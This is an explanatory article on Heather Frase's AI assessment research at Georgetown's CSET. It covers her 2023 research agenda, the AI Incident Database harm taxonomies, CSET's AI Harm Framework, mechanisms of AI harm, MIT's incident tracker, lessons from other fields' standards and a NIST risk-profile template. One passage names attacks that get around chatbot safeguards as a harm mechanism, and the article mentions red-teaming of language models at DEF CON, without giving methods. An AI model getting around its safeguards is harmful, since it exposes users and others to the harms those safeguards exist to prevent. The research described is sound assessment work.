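# Heather Frase's AI assessment research at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

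## How the research began and what it set out to do, 2021 to early 2023

AI assessment means finding out whether an AI system is safe and fit for use, using tools such as technical standards, testing, auditing, certification and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. From about 2022 Heather Frase, a specialist in testing defence systems, led research under that name at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. Frase and her colleagues asked how anyone can show that an AI system deserves trust, and what the US government should do to make that possible. They set out their plans in a research agenda in February 2023. Later papers covered standards and risk management, how to classify the harm that AI systems cause, and how governments should collect reports of AI incidents.

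CSET opened in January 2019 to give government and the media nonpartisan technical analysis of emerging technologies and their effects on security. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $55 million over five years to launch it and remained its main funder. When Open Philanthropy later added $42 million, CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million and its full-time staff at more than 50.

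### Frase's background in operational testing

Frase trained as a physicist and earned a doctorate in materials science at the California Institute of Technology. She then spent 14 years at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, where she supported the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. According to CSET, she led teams that chose what to measure in tests of major defence systems, planned how to collect the data and analysed the results. For the next eight years she did data analytics, computational modelling and machine learning on intelligence, defence and other federal contracts.

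Developmental tests, which engineers run while they are still building a system, check it against a written specification, such as a radar's required detection range. In an operational test, ordinary service members use the system under conditions as close to real use as the testers can arrange. The testers judge its effectiveness, meaning whether users can accomplish the mission with it, and its suitability, meaning whether the force can keep it running given its reliability, its upkeep and the training it demands. A radar can meet its entire specification and still fail an operational test if, for example, tired operators cannot tell its false alarms from real ones. A nominee to head the Pentagon office wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee about whether systems "work as expected and needed in modern warfare".

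Frase took up much the same question in her AI research. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, the February agenda, Frase (2023) described assessment methods as tools that help people identify risks, learn whether a technology "will meet their needs" and find out under what conditions its performance degrades. She added that some risks appear only after deployment. These concerns are all familiar in weapons testing, so her years in defence testing may have shaped them, though she does not draw that connection in the agenda.

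The dates of Frase's time at CSET are approximate because her biography on CSET's website, written in the past tense, gives neither a first nor a last day. The agenda's document number begins with 2022, which suggests that the project was under way before the end of that year, and CSET (2023) dates the start of its second round of incident coding to June 2022. Frase was a senior fellow by February 2023 and had left by 2025. INFORMS's *Heather Frase*, a speaker profile from a professional society for operations research, lists her as head of the company Veraitech, an adviser on AI testing at Virginia Tech's National Security Institute and lead scientist of an AI risk working group at MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks.

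### The AI Incident Database and the first taxonomy

CSET had been studying AI failures before Frase's agenda, largely through the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, launched the database in November 2020, modeling it on record-keeping in aviation safety and computer security. Anyone may submit a report. Editors group accounts of the same event from the popular, trade and academic press under a single incident number, as Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* explains. The database held more than 300 incidents by 2022, according to McGregor, Paeth and Lam's review of its first two years, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, and more than 1,200 by 2025, according to VCU's *The AI Incident Database*.

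The database is now run by a nonprofit with close ties to CSET, the Responsible AI Collaborative. UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* lists CSET among the organisations that make up the Collaborative. Zachary Arnold of CSET contributed to the first criteria for what counts as an incident. AI Incident Database's *About* lists Frase as one of three voting board members and Helen Toner, now CSET's executive director, as an emeritus member. The page does not give the date Frase joined the board, so her term may not overlap with her years at CSET, but the other ties mean that CSET's researchers were never fully independent of the database they relied on.

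Arnold and Toner, with Sean McGregor, the database's founder, and others, built the first scheme for classifying the incidents in the database. McGregor (2021) announced it in July 2021 in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*. Georgetown students coded each incident by filling in a form, and Hoffmann and Frase (2023) report a total of 100 coded incidents in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*. The form's 28 fields cover the type and severity of harm, the sector, the developer, the system's level of autonomy, whether the event was an accident, and what went wrong inside the system.

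The results are still available in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. Coders judged 72 of the 100 incidents to be accidents and only four to be deliberate or expected. They rated 46 as negligible in severity and six as severe; people died in eight. They recorded harm in 41 cases, a near miss in 15, and "unclear" in the other 44. The severity scale added to the uncertainty because its definitions combined actual and averted harm. An incident counted as severe if a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so a fatal crash and a narrowly avoided one could get the same rating.

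The counts also don't measure how common each kind of harm is in the world. McGregor pointed out that most people submitting incidents lived in the English-speaking world, and that staff of the Partnership's member organisations had supplied much of the early data, a major reason Google, Facebook and Amazon ranked so high among the companies named.

The taxonomy also contributed to a policy paper, *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), which sorted failures into three kinds. In a failure of robustness, unusual inputs or surroundings make the system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer wanted. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Arnold and Toner asked US policymakers to help companies share information about accidents and near misses, fund safety research,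 invest in standards and testing capacity, and work with other countries. They also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to build a national testbed for stress-testing public and private systems. Frase's programme took up most of this list, though she put less weight on preventing accidents through new safety science and more on ways to check what developers had already built.

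### The agenda of February 2023

Frase started from three trends: AI systems were becoming more capable, more pervasive and easier to make. People with no technical training could already build and deploy them with ready-made software. Without standards and methods of control, she expected harmful events to become highly probable. She also thought poor or unevenly adopted assessment could slow down useful AI or put a heavy burden on the economy. Judging by other transformative technologies, she expected standards, processes and policies for safe AI to take a long time to develop, potentially decades. She wanted to shorten that process and offer something usable in the meantime.

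The agenda has four aims:

- to understand, and contribute to, the development and adoption of standards, testing procedures, best practices, regulation, auditing and certification;
- to describe the variety of AI products, tools, services, data and resources, so far as it affects how people can assess them;
- to establish what further infrastructure, academic research, tools or money would be needed before organisations could demonstrate that their systems meet the standards;
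- to compare assessment practice across sectors and governments around the world.

Frase divided the first phase of work into four strands. The foundational strand was a gap analysis. Researchers would list the features of AI systems that matter for judging quality, safety and trust, inventory the guidance, code and software already available, both open-source and commercial, and identify what was missing. The result would also give a baseline for comparing the United States with its partners and adversaries in a later phase.

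A second strand concerned adoption, because an assessment method reduces no risk if nobody uses it. The plan was to study how other fields had developed their standards and got people to follow them, and how organisations were coping with the AI rules already in force. In this strand Frase also defined the quality she most wanted in an assessment process, which she called "scalable". A scalable process is general enough for people to adapt it to the wide range of AI systems, yet specific enough that its results can guide action to reduce risk.

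The research on risks and vulnerabilities continued the joint work with the AIID. CSET would help add incidents, refine the definition of harm and revise the 2021 taxonomy so that it separated harm from vulnerability and led coders to more consistent answers. Both changes to the taxonomy addressed weaknesses visible in the first hundred cases. Frase hoped that better-structured data would support trend analysis and even forecasts, and she noted that several groups were then trying to set up their own incident collections. She warned that collecting data has little value if nobody can extract actionable information from it. The AI Harm Framework and the later proposals on incident reporting developed from this research.

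The fourth strand covered "AI enablers," Frase's term for products and services that speed up or simplify the making of AI. Examples include automated machine learning, low-code tools that replace programming with a simple interface, and composable AI, which lets users assemble a system from ready-made parts. If such a tool lacks good testing practices, the weakness can pass into the many systems people build with it. Likewise, a check built into the tool could reach builders who would never read a standard. Frase planned to estimate the size of the market, find out which federal agencies were buying enablers and how much they spent, and examine what assessment features the products offered. This strand was the most original part of the agenda, and it depended on purchasing data that CSET had not yet gathered.

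Frase wrote mainly for US policymakers and government agencies, which fits her frequent references to national security and competitiveness. She also explained how knowing the risks would help other readers. Developers could fix problems before release, users could make informed choices about products, and oversight bodies could check that systems complied with laws and ethical standards.

Frase worked with a small team. Mia Hoffmann, a research fellow, became her co-author on classifying harm. Mina Narayanan worked on the early development of the second taxonomy and on the coding, and later on standards and governance. Frase thanked Karson Elmgren and Christian Schoeberl, among other colleagues, for feedback, assistance and editing on the agenda. Ren Bin Lee Dixon later wrote the main papers on incident reporting with her. The research continued after Frase left. CSET's current web page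 on it, *Assessment*, still describes the work in almost the words of her first aim and lists Narayanan, Hoffmann (now non-resident) and Owen Daniels as the people involved.

### Does the variety of AI rule out a common method?

The agenda's title is also its main argument. AI systems differ in what they do and produce, and their makers use different tools and types of data. These differences require different metrics, procedures and resources, so Frase concluded that no single approach can adequately assess all AI systems and that a collection of approaches is necessary.

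The incident data give this some support. No type of harm dominates the hundred cases that CSET coded in the first round. Harm to social or political systems appears in 19, psychological harm in 18, harm to physical health or safety in 17, harm to civil liberties in 16 and financial harm in 12. The AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, an early reading of the coding, went further and claimed that existing processes such as formal lab tests and independent certification were ready for only the 24 percent of incidents that concerned physical health and safety. That figure rests on a judgement about which processes suit which harms, and nobody had tried the processes on the remaining incidents. A laboratory can test a hiring system for bias, for example, though the test would be very different from a crash test.

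Varied assessment also matters over time, even for one kind of system. In 2023 the US government backed a public exercise in which hackers at the DEF CON convention would probe large language models from several companies. Frase welcomed it. CSET's *An AI Reckoning Coming in August* quotes her telling Politico that the event would deliver a great deal quickly but was "not sufficient", because some problems would take longer to find. CSET's *Harris to Meet With CEOs About Artificial Intelligence Risks* quotes her telling the Associated Press that a one-time event might be less thorough than a prolonged audit.

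Assessments of different systems still have steps in common. Frase closed the agenda with three examples of AI: a program that diagnoses faults in a vehicle, one that screens job applicants, and one that assists decision-makers at the highest levels of government. For the first, an assessor would count missed faults and false alarms. For the second, the assessor would also compare outcomes between groups of applicants, and for the third would have to ask whether officials make better decisions with the system than without it. The measurements differ, but in all three cases someone must state the intended use, test under realistic conditions, record the failures and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Pentagon's operational testers have long worked this way, assessing both ships and radios for effectiveness and suitability but writing a separate test plan for each. The 2021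 taxonomy also used one form for a hundred very different incidents.

So the argument holds against a single universal test with fixed metrics and one pass mark, but not against a shared procedure, which Frase's own definition of a scalable process assumes is possible. The harder problem is that the definition requires a process to be both general and specific, and these requirements conflict. The steps that carry over most easily from one system to another, such as "identify the risks", tell an engineer the least about what to do. Frase gave no measure of how general or how specific is enough, and no example of a method that passes or fails, so the agenda left "scalable" as a goal that nobody could yet check. Five months later, Hoffmann and Frase made a first attempt to meet both requirements, in a framework for classifying harm that fixes a small set of core elements and leaves each organisation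 to define them for its own data.

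## Classifying AI harm from real incidents, 2022 to 2025

By 2023, two public collections of AI incidents, the AIID and the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), showed cases rising steeply, but their totals differed widely. Hoffmann and Frase thought this was probably because the collections defined AI harm differently and gathered cases in different ways. Two analysts could therefore reach conflicting recommendations with no way to find out why. CSET published the AI Harm Framework in July 2023 to make such differences visible by having users write down the definitions they chose.

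The framework is based on a year of coding about 100 AIID incidents. Hoffmann and Frase also consulted outside bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which was then planning its own incident monitor.

### The four elements of an AI harm

A case counts as AI harm only if it includes an entity that experiences the harm, a harm event or harm issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The entity can be a person, a group, a company, a place, a product, a government agency or the natural environment.

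A harm event is harm that definitely occurred, while a harm issue is harm that did not occur but reasonably could have. An example of an issue is "snow-blindness" in self-driving cars, whose sensors and software detect lanes and obstacles less well in bad weather. Developers can use issues to decide what to fix before anyone gets hurt. Events help them judge whether existing safeguards work, and sometimes reveal harm that nobody had foreseen.

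In an overview for policymakers, CSET divided potential harm further, into three types. Harm is "probable" when a deployed system has a known weakness and people are exposed to it now. It is "implied" when the evidence is indirect, as in a 2020 study in which a diagnostic program trained on widely used X-ray datasets missed illness more often in some groups. "Speculative" harm depends on systems that do not exist, such as an American AI that launches nuclear weapons by accident.

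The framework also separates tangible from intangible harm. A third party can observe tangible harm and verify with certainty whether it happened. The suggested categories are injury and other harm to people's health, loss of money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Nobody can directly observe intangible harm, though it may have visible effects. An onlooker can see a child cry at a violent video but can't see the psychological harm, which could also occur in a child who doesn't cry. The suggested categories include bias, detrimental content and violations of privacy or of civil rights. One incident can involve both types. A Dutch tax authority's risk model led to false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands of families, which put many of them into debt (tangible), and it treated a second nationality as a sign of risk (intangible).

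The test for a direct link is whether the harm would have happened if the AI had been absent or had behaved differently. The AI need not be the only cause, and it need not malfunction. Harm can also occur when people misuse a system or make mistakes in operating it, or when the system works as intended. But the AI's presence alone is not enough. CSET gives the example of a child who dials a random number on a phone and runs up a large bill. The phone may contain an AI assistant, but the assistant had nothing to do with the call.

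The test can be hard to apply because nobody can rerun an accident without the software. After leaving CSET, Frase co-wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which acknowledges that the answer is sometimes unattainable. Even a company required by law to report may have lost the logs or never kept them.

### How CSET filled in the blanks

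The framework deliberately leaves AI undefined. Governments' definitions tend to be vague, and academic ones often depend on technical details that news reports leave out. Users are expected to choose a definition that suits their question, adjust the categories, document their choices, test them on sample incidents and revise.

For its own coding in the AI Harm Taxonomy for AIID, CSET defines AI as machines' ability to learn and to do things that normally take human intelligence, such as reasoning. The definition includes machine learning and other contemporary techniques but excludes statistical formulas, rule-based programs and traditional automation. Annotators who could not tell an AI from a system of expert rules were to answer "maybe", according to the field definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*.

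The taxonomy's threshold for tangible harm is low enough that scraped skin counts as an injury. The harmed entity must be specific and potentially identifiable, such as a patient misdiagnosed by a faulty diagnostic tool. CSET also added a "near miss" level between event and issue for cases where only luck or an unusual intervention prevented harm.

For intangible harm the taxonomy tracks only three types "of special interest":

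- detrimental content, such as misinformation and hate speech;
- differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, such as race or sex;
- harm to civil liberties, civil rights, human rights or democratic norms.

Hoffmann and Frase chose these harms because they came up often in the database, mattered to policymakers and were relatively easy to assess. They left psychological harm and privacy violations for possible later editions. The harmed group need only be "characterizable", meaning an annotator can describe its members by a shared trait or experience. For instance, Google's advertising system showed ads for criminal-record checks more often on searches for names that suggested the person was Black, so an annotator can describe the harmed group without identifying any one victim.

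CSET did not distinguish events from issues for intangible harm because the reports rarely contained enough detail. The annotators' instructions describe detrimental content as often harmless in itself, though it can lead to injury or loss. A count of "intangible harms" therefore combines cases where people were hurt with cases where content might have hurt someone. The 2021 severity scale had a similar flaw, which the new taxonomy corrected only for tangible harm.

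### Testing the definitions on cases

Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the levels of tangible harm with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the intersection is empty, nobody is in danger, but the same failure could plausibly hurt someone another day, so it is a harm issue.

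Each version has the same fault and differs only in its surroundings. A regulator counting casualties needs the first version, but an engineer looking for the fault could learn as much from the third, which is the least likely to make the news.

Two transport accidents show how the direct link works. In 2017 a driverless metro train on a trial run in Delhi crashed through a depot wall. Jacob's *Driverless metro crash a human error* reports that the operator blamed staff for moving the train out of the workshop without testing its brakes, which had been disabled. Hoffmann and Frase conclude that this was not an AI harm, because the train's AI functions played no part in the crash. One could object that, without automation, a human driver might have noticed the disabled brakes in time to prevent the crash. Excluding the crash makes sense only if the test concerns what the AI did, not the decision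 to run a train without a driver.

The other accident is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Arizona in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers, according to investigators' documents described in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019). Hoffmann and Frase count her death as an AI harm because the software was slow to recognise her as a pedestrian. According to news reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 4*, the safety driver was streaming a television show, and police found that the crash was "entirely avoidable". Either a better program or an attentive driver might have saved her, so both failures pass the counterfactual test. The framework can therefore establish that AI contributed to a death, but not how to divide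 the blame between the software and the driver.

Whether the kidney case counts as AI harm depends on the definition of AI. For decades doctors estimated kidney function with an equation that included a multiplier for race, and a 2019 study in a Massachusetts hospital system found that it understated the risk to African-American patients. Hoffmann and Frase believe the equation probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. Although the harm is real and directly linked to the equation, the taxonomy excludes the case because the equation is a formula. On the AI Incident Database's page for *Incident 79*, the database's entry alleges that the equation's developers "deployed an AI system", but the CSET annotator wrote, "There is no AI."

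The Boeing 737 Max is harder to classify. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automated system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor readings. Hoffmann and Frase mention the crashes when they introduce tangible harm, as a prominent case involving an "algorithmic system", but they never call MCAS an AI. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 3*, CSET's annotator noted that it was unclear whether the system relied on machine learning or on "sophisticated rules". If it used rules, the taxonomy excludes it. The OECD's monitor applies a wider definition, and an automated note in its *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) classes MCAS as AI because it makes automated decisions from sensor data.

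A case can count under one version of the framework and not under another, even when both users follow the instructions. Hoffmann and Frase expressly allow this, and suggest that anyone studying algorithmic harm in general might include rule-based systems. Whether a user includes them determines whether 346 deaths appear in a table of AI fatalities. Two such tables can therefore differ, but a reader can trace the difference to a written definition if both users have published theirs.

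### The coding, June 2022 to June 2024

Two annotators coded each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed the results, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. The work ended in June 2024.

Sources differ on how many incidents CSET coded. CSET gives the number as "nearly 300" in its repository for the taxonomy and "more than 200" in its 2025 report on harm mechanisms. Paeth and colleagues, writing in 2024 shortly after the coding stopped, give the most exact count, 214 incidents in the AIID with CSET classifications. That is the safer figure for anyone using the public data. The larger number probably includes incidents that annotators worked on but that never got through review to publication, though CSET does not explain the difference.

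The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give results for all the coded incidents and, separately, for those that met CSET's definition of AI harm. These are the eight largest sectors:

| Sector | All coded incidents | Incidents meeting CSET's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 |
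| Wholesale and retail trade | 20 | 13 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Education | 15 | 6 |
| Human health and social work | 15 | 7 |
| Public administration | 13 | 9 |

Applying CSET's definition reduces the total number of sector labels by about a third, from 268 to 174. An incident can have more than one label. The definition excludes more than half of the cases in education and health but only two of the 16 in law enforcement. The charts don't show which of the four elements the excluded cases lacked. Annotators recorded differential treatment most often by race, in 43 incidents, and next by sex, in 21. Under CSET's definition, these fall to 37 and 18.

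As with the first hundred cases, these counts are not rates of AI harm. CSET did not choose the incidents at random, so the shares may not match the rest of the AIID. The database is itself skewed towards English-language reports, which made up more than 99 percent of its reports in March 2023, and towards events that make news. It probably misses many problems that developers find before release, because they seldom publish them.

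Entries can also differ widely in how much harm they cover. Paeth and colleagues describe one that covers more than a dozen fatal Tesla crashes, and they ask whether the Dutch benefits scandal should count as one incident or as one for each family. When harm is spread thinly over a whole society, as when a recommendation system promotes false claims about an election, editors may not be able to name an individual victim.

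Annotators agreed most readily about deaths and least about intangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Scottish football club whose AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would see an inconvenience, while others might argue that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. CSET reduced the disagreement by refining its definitions and adding questions about the setting of each incident. Some remained, partly because annotators brought different cultural and personal experience, as Paeth and colleagues acknowledge. Neither paper gives a rate of agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how much the published labels depend on who assigned them.

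### Six mechanisms of harm

CSET's coding recorded what kind of harm occurred. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, October 2025), which Frase did not co-author, used the same incidents to examine how harm comes about. It identified six recurring patterns in the chain of events between a system's deployment and the harm.

Three of them are intentional. In "harm by design," the developer builds a system to do damage, as with apps that make fake nude images of real people. Hoffmann also puts military targeting systems here, while noting that their use can be lawful. In "misuse," a user uses a system for harm against the developer's wishes, as when state-backed hackers used ChatGPT for phishing. The third is an attack on the AI system itself, often to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

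The other three are unintentional. "AI failure" covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. In Arkansas, a flawed algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19 percent of the people in a Medicaid programme. "Failure of human oversight" occurs when the person meant to catch an error does not. A testing company used voice recognition to detect cheating on an English exam that the UK accepted for visas, and the software flagged 97 percent of recordings. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas based on their decisions.

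"Integration harm" occurs when a working system is used in the wrong setting. After Chicago's police adopted a gunfire detector, officers responded to its alerts about 70 times a day and reached emergency callers more slowly. No one had misused the detector, and the harm did not depend on a malfunction. Testing only the detector's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, which supports Frase's argument in the 2023 agenda for using several assessment methods.

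Hoffmann then sorted a random sample of 200 AIID incidents into the six groups, because the original set was not random and the database had grown by more than half since 2023. AI failures contributed to 89 incidents, the most of any mechanism. In another 48, almost a quarter of the sample, she could not tell harm by design from misuse because outsiders did not know which model had been used or what its developer had intended. The distinction matters for policy because a product ban targets the developer, whereas misuse calls for action against users.

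The check shows that the six groups can accommodate a wider set of incidents, but it gives less support to the exact proportions. Hoffmann reports no second coder. When she could not tell whether an incident was harm by design or integration harm, she assumed the harm was unintentional, which may have inflated the unintentional share. An incident can also involve several mechanisms, as the Uber death did.

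### Does more capable AI cause more harm?

Hoffmann also concluded that, to date, the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Many policies use the computing power that went into training a model as a sign of how dangerous it might be. She objects that this overlooks simpler systems. The Arkansas algorithm and the visa software, two of her examples, were both far from the frontier of AI, so rules that apply only above a computing threshold would not have covered them.

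The report does not test the stronger claim that a system's capability correlates with the harm it does. Hoffmann did not score the systems for capability or compare such scores with harm. She also had no count of deployments, which incident data do not supply, so she could not calculate how often each kind of system causes an incident. If simple systems caused 100 incidents in a million deployments and advanced ones caused 50 in 10,000, the simple systems would account for two-thirds of the incidents, but each advanced system would be 50 times as likely to cause one.

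The effect of relying on news reports is less clear. Hoffmann suspects that journalists over-report the misuse of generative AI and overlook integration harm. If so, a fuller record might contain even more harm from simple systems. But a record of past incidents is weak evidence about rare disasters that have not yet happened, and such disasters are the main reason for regulating by capability.

Capability probably matters more for some mechanisms of harm than for others. A badly planned shift schedule hurts workers even if the software behind it is simple, but a criminal who wants working malware gains from a better model. Hoffmann finds that general-purpose models account for more of the AIID's misuse cases than specialised systems do, and she suggests that restricting access to especially capable models can reduce misuse. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those behind the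 incidents she studied, so even if capability and harm were only weakly related up to 2025, that would be poor evidence about the newer models. Her case for regulating simple systems holds up, but it isn't a good reason to pay less attention to powerful ones.

### Later taxonomies and MIT's incident tracker

Hoffmann and Frase had hoped that other organisations would build on their framework, so that data from different collections could be combined. The volunteers who wrote a new taxonomy for the AIAAIC repository reviewed CSET's framework and drew on existing taxonomies, but produced their own scheme, with nine main categories and 69 subcategories. The two collections whose totals had prompted the framework therefore still had no common classification. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), presenting the new scheme in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic,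 and Automation Harms*, complain that existing taxonomies tend to serve practitioners and governments more than the public. They also write that CSET characterises harm "largely from a safety perspective", which is only partly fair, since discrimination and civil rights are two of CSET's three special interests.

CSET's categories had more influence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, April 2025) described a tool that uses a large language model to classify every report in the AIID. Human coders at CSET had taken two years to classify a few hundred incidents. The tool became the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?* covers 1,600 incidents.

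In 2023 Hoffmann and Frase planned to add measures of how severe a harm is and how widely it spreads, but CSET had not finished that work. The tracker now rates severity on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in each of 13 categories. Ten of these come from CSET's taxonomy, according to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, and the project added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. The tracker still rates one incident at a time, so it does not capture harm that builds up over many events, such as the loss of jobs.

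Automation has not removed disagreement over how to classify AI harm. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research each rated the severity of ten incidents in ten categories. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a score conventionally considered only "fair". Several language models agreed with the pair's final consensus at least that well. After the project refined its instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human baseline on all five of the tracker's classification schemes.

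That is a modest standard, because two people who disagree will usually each be closer to their joint verdict than to each other. A model can therefore match the 0.31 and still follow the consensus less closely than either person did. The project also refined its instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the final comparison, and it plans a larger study with some incidents held back. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94 percent of the time. This consistency makes trends easier to follow, but a consistent model can also repeat the same mistake across all 1,600 incidents.

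## Standards, testing and risk management, 2022 to 2025

While annotators were coding incidents in the second half of 2022, Frase's team began its study of standards in other fields. CSET and another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, held five working sessions between July and October. Invited speakers presented case studies to a group from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), which Frase co-wrote with three others, draws 11 recommendations from the discussions.

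### Lessons from five other fields

The group looked at banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. International bank supervisors use five indicators to judge how much damage a bank's failure would do: its size, its cross-border business, its links to other institutions, its complexity and how easily others could replace it. Narayanan and colleagues wanted operators of critical infrastructure to develop similar indicators for their AI systems, because a flaw in one widely used model can spread to everything built on it. Instacart and Snapchat, for instance, had both built applications on GPT-4.

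One banking standard lets large banks choose, within a range, how much of a financial buffer to hold. A speaker noted that they typically pick the riskiest permitted level because it is the most profitable. Companies would probably do the same if an AI standard included a range.

Narayanan and colleagues drew a lesson about retesting from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a device skip some tests if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already approved. A manufacturer can then make one small change after another until the product differs greatly from the version that was tested, a problem known as "predicate creep". They advised agencies to match tests to risk and to repeat them as systems change. They also asked the Pentagon to stop relying on price and purchasing route to decide how closely to oversee AI testing. Programmes that cost at least $3.065 billion to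 procure, in 2020 dollars, get more thorough testing, but cheaper AI systems can also give commanders bad advice.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010. But it also offers small firms free visits from consultants who work separately from its inspectors and do not report violations to enforcement staff. Narayanan and colleagues proposed a similar AI Compliance Assistance Office in the Commerce Department. They cited a European Union estimate that a small business without a quality management system could pay a couple of hundred thousand euros to make one high-risk AI product comply.

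Voluntary standards can spread too. Developers adopted LEED, a private standard for green buildings, partly because efficient buildings save money. One comparison found that LEED buildings had 50 percent lower greenhouse gas emissions from water use than conventional buildings, but only 5 percent lower emissions from transport. Other researchers have found a weaker link between LEED and environmental results than people had assumed. Wide adoption therefore doesn't prove that a standard works. Narayanan and colleagues asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support testbeds that would check whether AI standards work.

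That problem was still open in 2026. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, suggests a way to judge whether standards achieve their aims. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* calls the method a "theory of change" and notes that AI standards often lack clear metrics.

Narayanan and colleagues' boldest recommendation was for the G7 countries to discuss an AI equivalent of the "grey" and "black" lists that the Financial Action Task Force uses to fight money laundering. The Task Force, an intergovernmental body, lists countries that enforce its standards poorly, and 72 of the 98 countries it had listed later reformed enough to come off. The AI lists would include companies as well as countries. The 72 removals don't show how many countries would have reformed anyway. The Task Force also judges countries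 against existing standards, while the proposed AI grey list would cover "questionable conduct", which is too vague to apply fairly.

### Why AI standards are harder

Narayanan and colleagues give two main reasons why AI standards have been slow to emerge. People do not agree on what AI is, which makes it hard to agree on how to measure it. The technology also changes quickly and varies with its use, so a standard written for one type of system may soon be obsolete or not fit others.

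They give a deeper reason in their discussion of medical devices. Engineers can usually trace a device's risks to known features, such as an electric current above a certain threshold. If a new version has no new hazardous feature, they can reuse the old test results. Nobody understands AI models well enough to do this reliably. A change in training data or model size can have unexpected effects, and an unchanged system can behave differently in new surroundings.

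The group chose fields with well-established standards, so its cases show more about how successful standards mature than about why others never take hold. Several recommendations also depended on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### The NIST framework and CSET's template

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after receiving comments on a draft from CSET (2022) and others. It is voluntary guidance for anyone who builds or uses AI, and it has four functions:

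- **Govern** sets the policies, responsibilities and resources on which the other functions depend.
- **Map** establishes the context, including what the system is for and whom it may affect.
- **Measure** analyses, tests and monitors the risks.
- **Manage** decides which risks to deal with first and what to do about them.

NIST divides each function into categories of action and then into subcategories, which describe the outcomes. An organisation may need to measure risk while designing a system, while training the model and again once people are using it, because the functions are not consecutive steps.

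Because the framework has to suit every kind of organisation, NIST suggested that users write "profiles", which apply it to a particular use. A profile can describe how an organisation manages risk now (a "current" profile) or how it should (a "target" profile). In 2023 Frase's team at CSET published a template for these profiles, the *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*. The writer describes the system and its expected conditions of use, identifies everyone it affects, and names who can approve work and who can accept a risk. For each stage of the system's life, the writer lists the decisions required, the people and equipment needed, and the conditions for moving on. The writer then ranks NIST's subcategories by their importance to each reader.

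Frase's background in defence testing is more evident in the template than in her agenda. CSET acknowledges that the template's layout was influenced by the test and evaluation master plan of the Pentagon office she had supported.

Suppose a county wants software to check signatures on mail ballots. Part of its target profile might look like this:

| Part of the template | Possible entry |
|---|---|
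| Scope | The software compares the signature on each envelope with the one on file. It may accept a ballot but must send doubtful ones to staff. |
| People affected who don't use it | Voters, especially those whose signatures have changed with age or illness |
| Authority to accept risk | The county's chief election official |
| Condition for starting use | In a trial on past envelopes, the software flags no more than 5 percent of valid signatures in any age group and misses no more than an agreed share of forgeries. |
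| Monitoring | Staff recheck a random sample of accepted envelopes every day. |
| Reasons to revise the profile | A new version of the software, or new scanners |

The county still has to decide whether 5 percent is the right limit. At that limit, staff could have to check 5,000 out of 100,000 valid mail ballots by hand. The county must also set its own priorities. In CSET's sample ranking for a system's operator, monitoring after launch is a high priority and testing under realistic conditions only a medium one. A county whose mistakes could deprive people of their votes would have good reason to rank both high.

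The template partly provides the "scalable" process that Frase wanted, one both general and specific. Completing the general form produces a specific profile, but whoever fills it in must make the hardest choices. CSET consulted government agencies and researchers on the template but published no completed profile with it, so its value in practice is hard to judge. CSET researchers later collected more than 1,200 papers, reports and other resources on how to carry out such guidance, according to CSET's *Operationalizing AI Guidance*.

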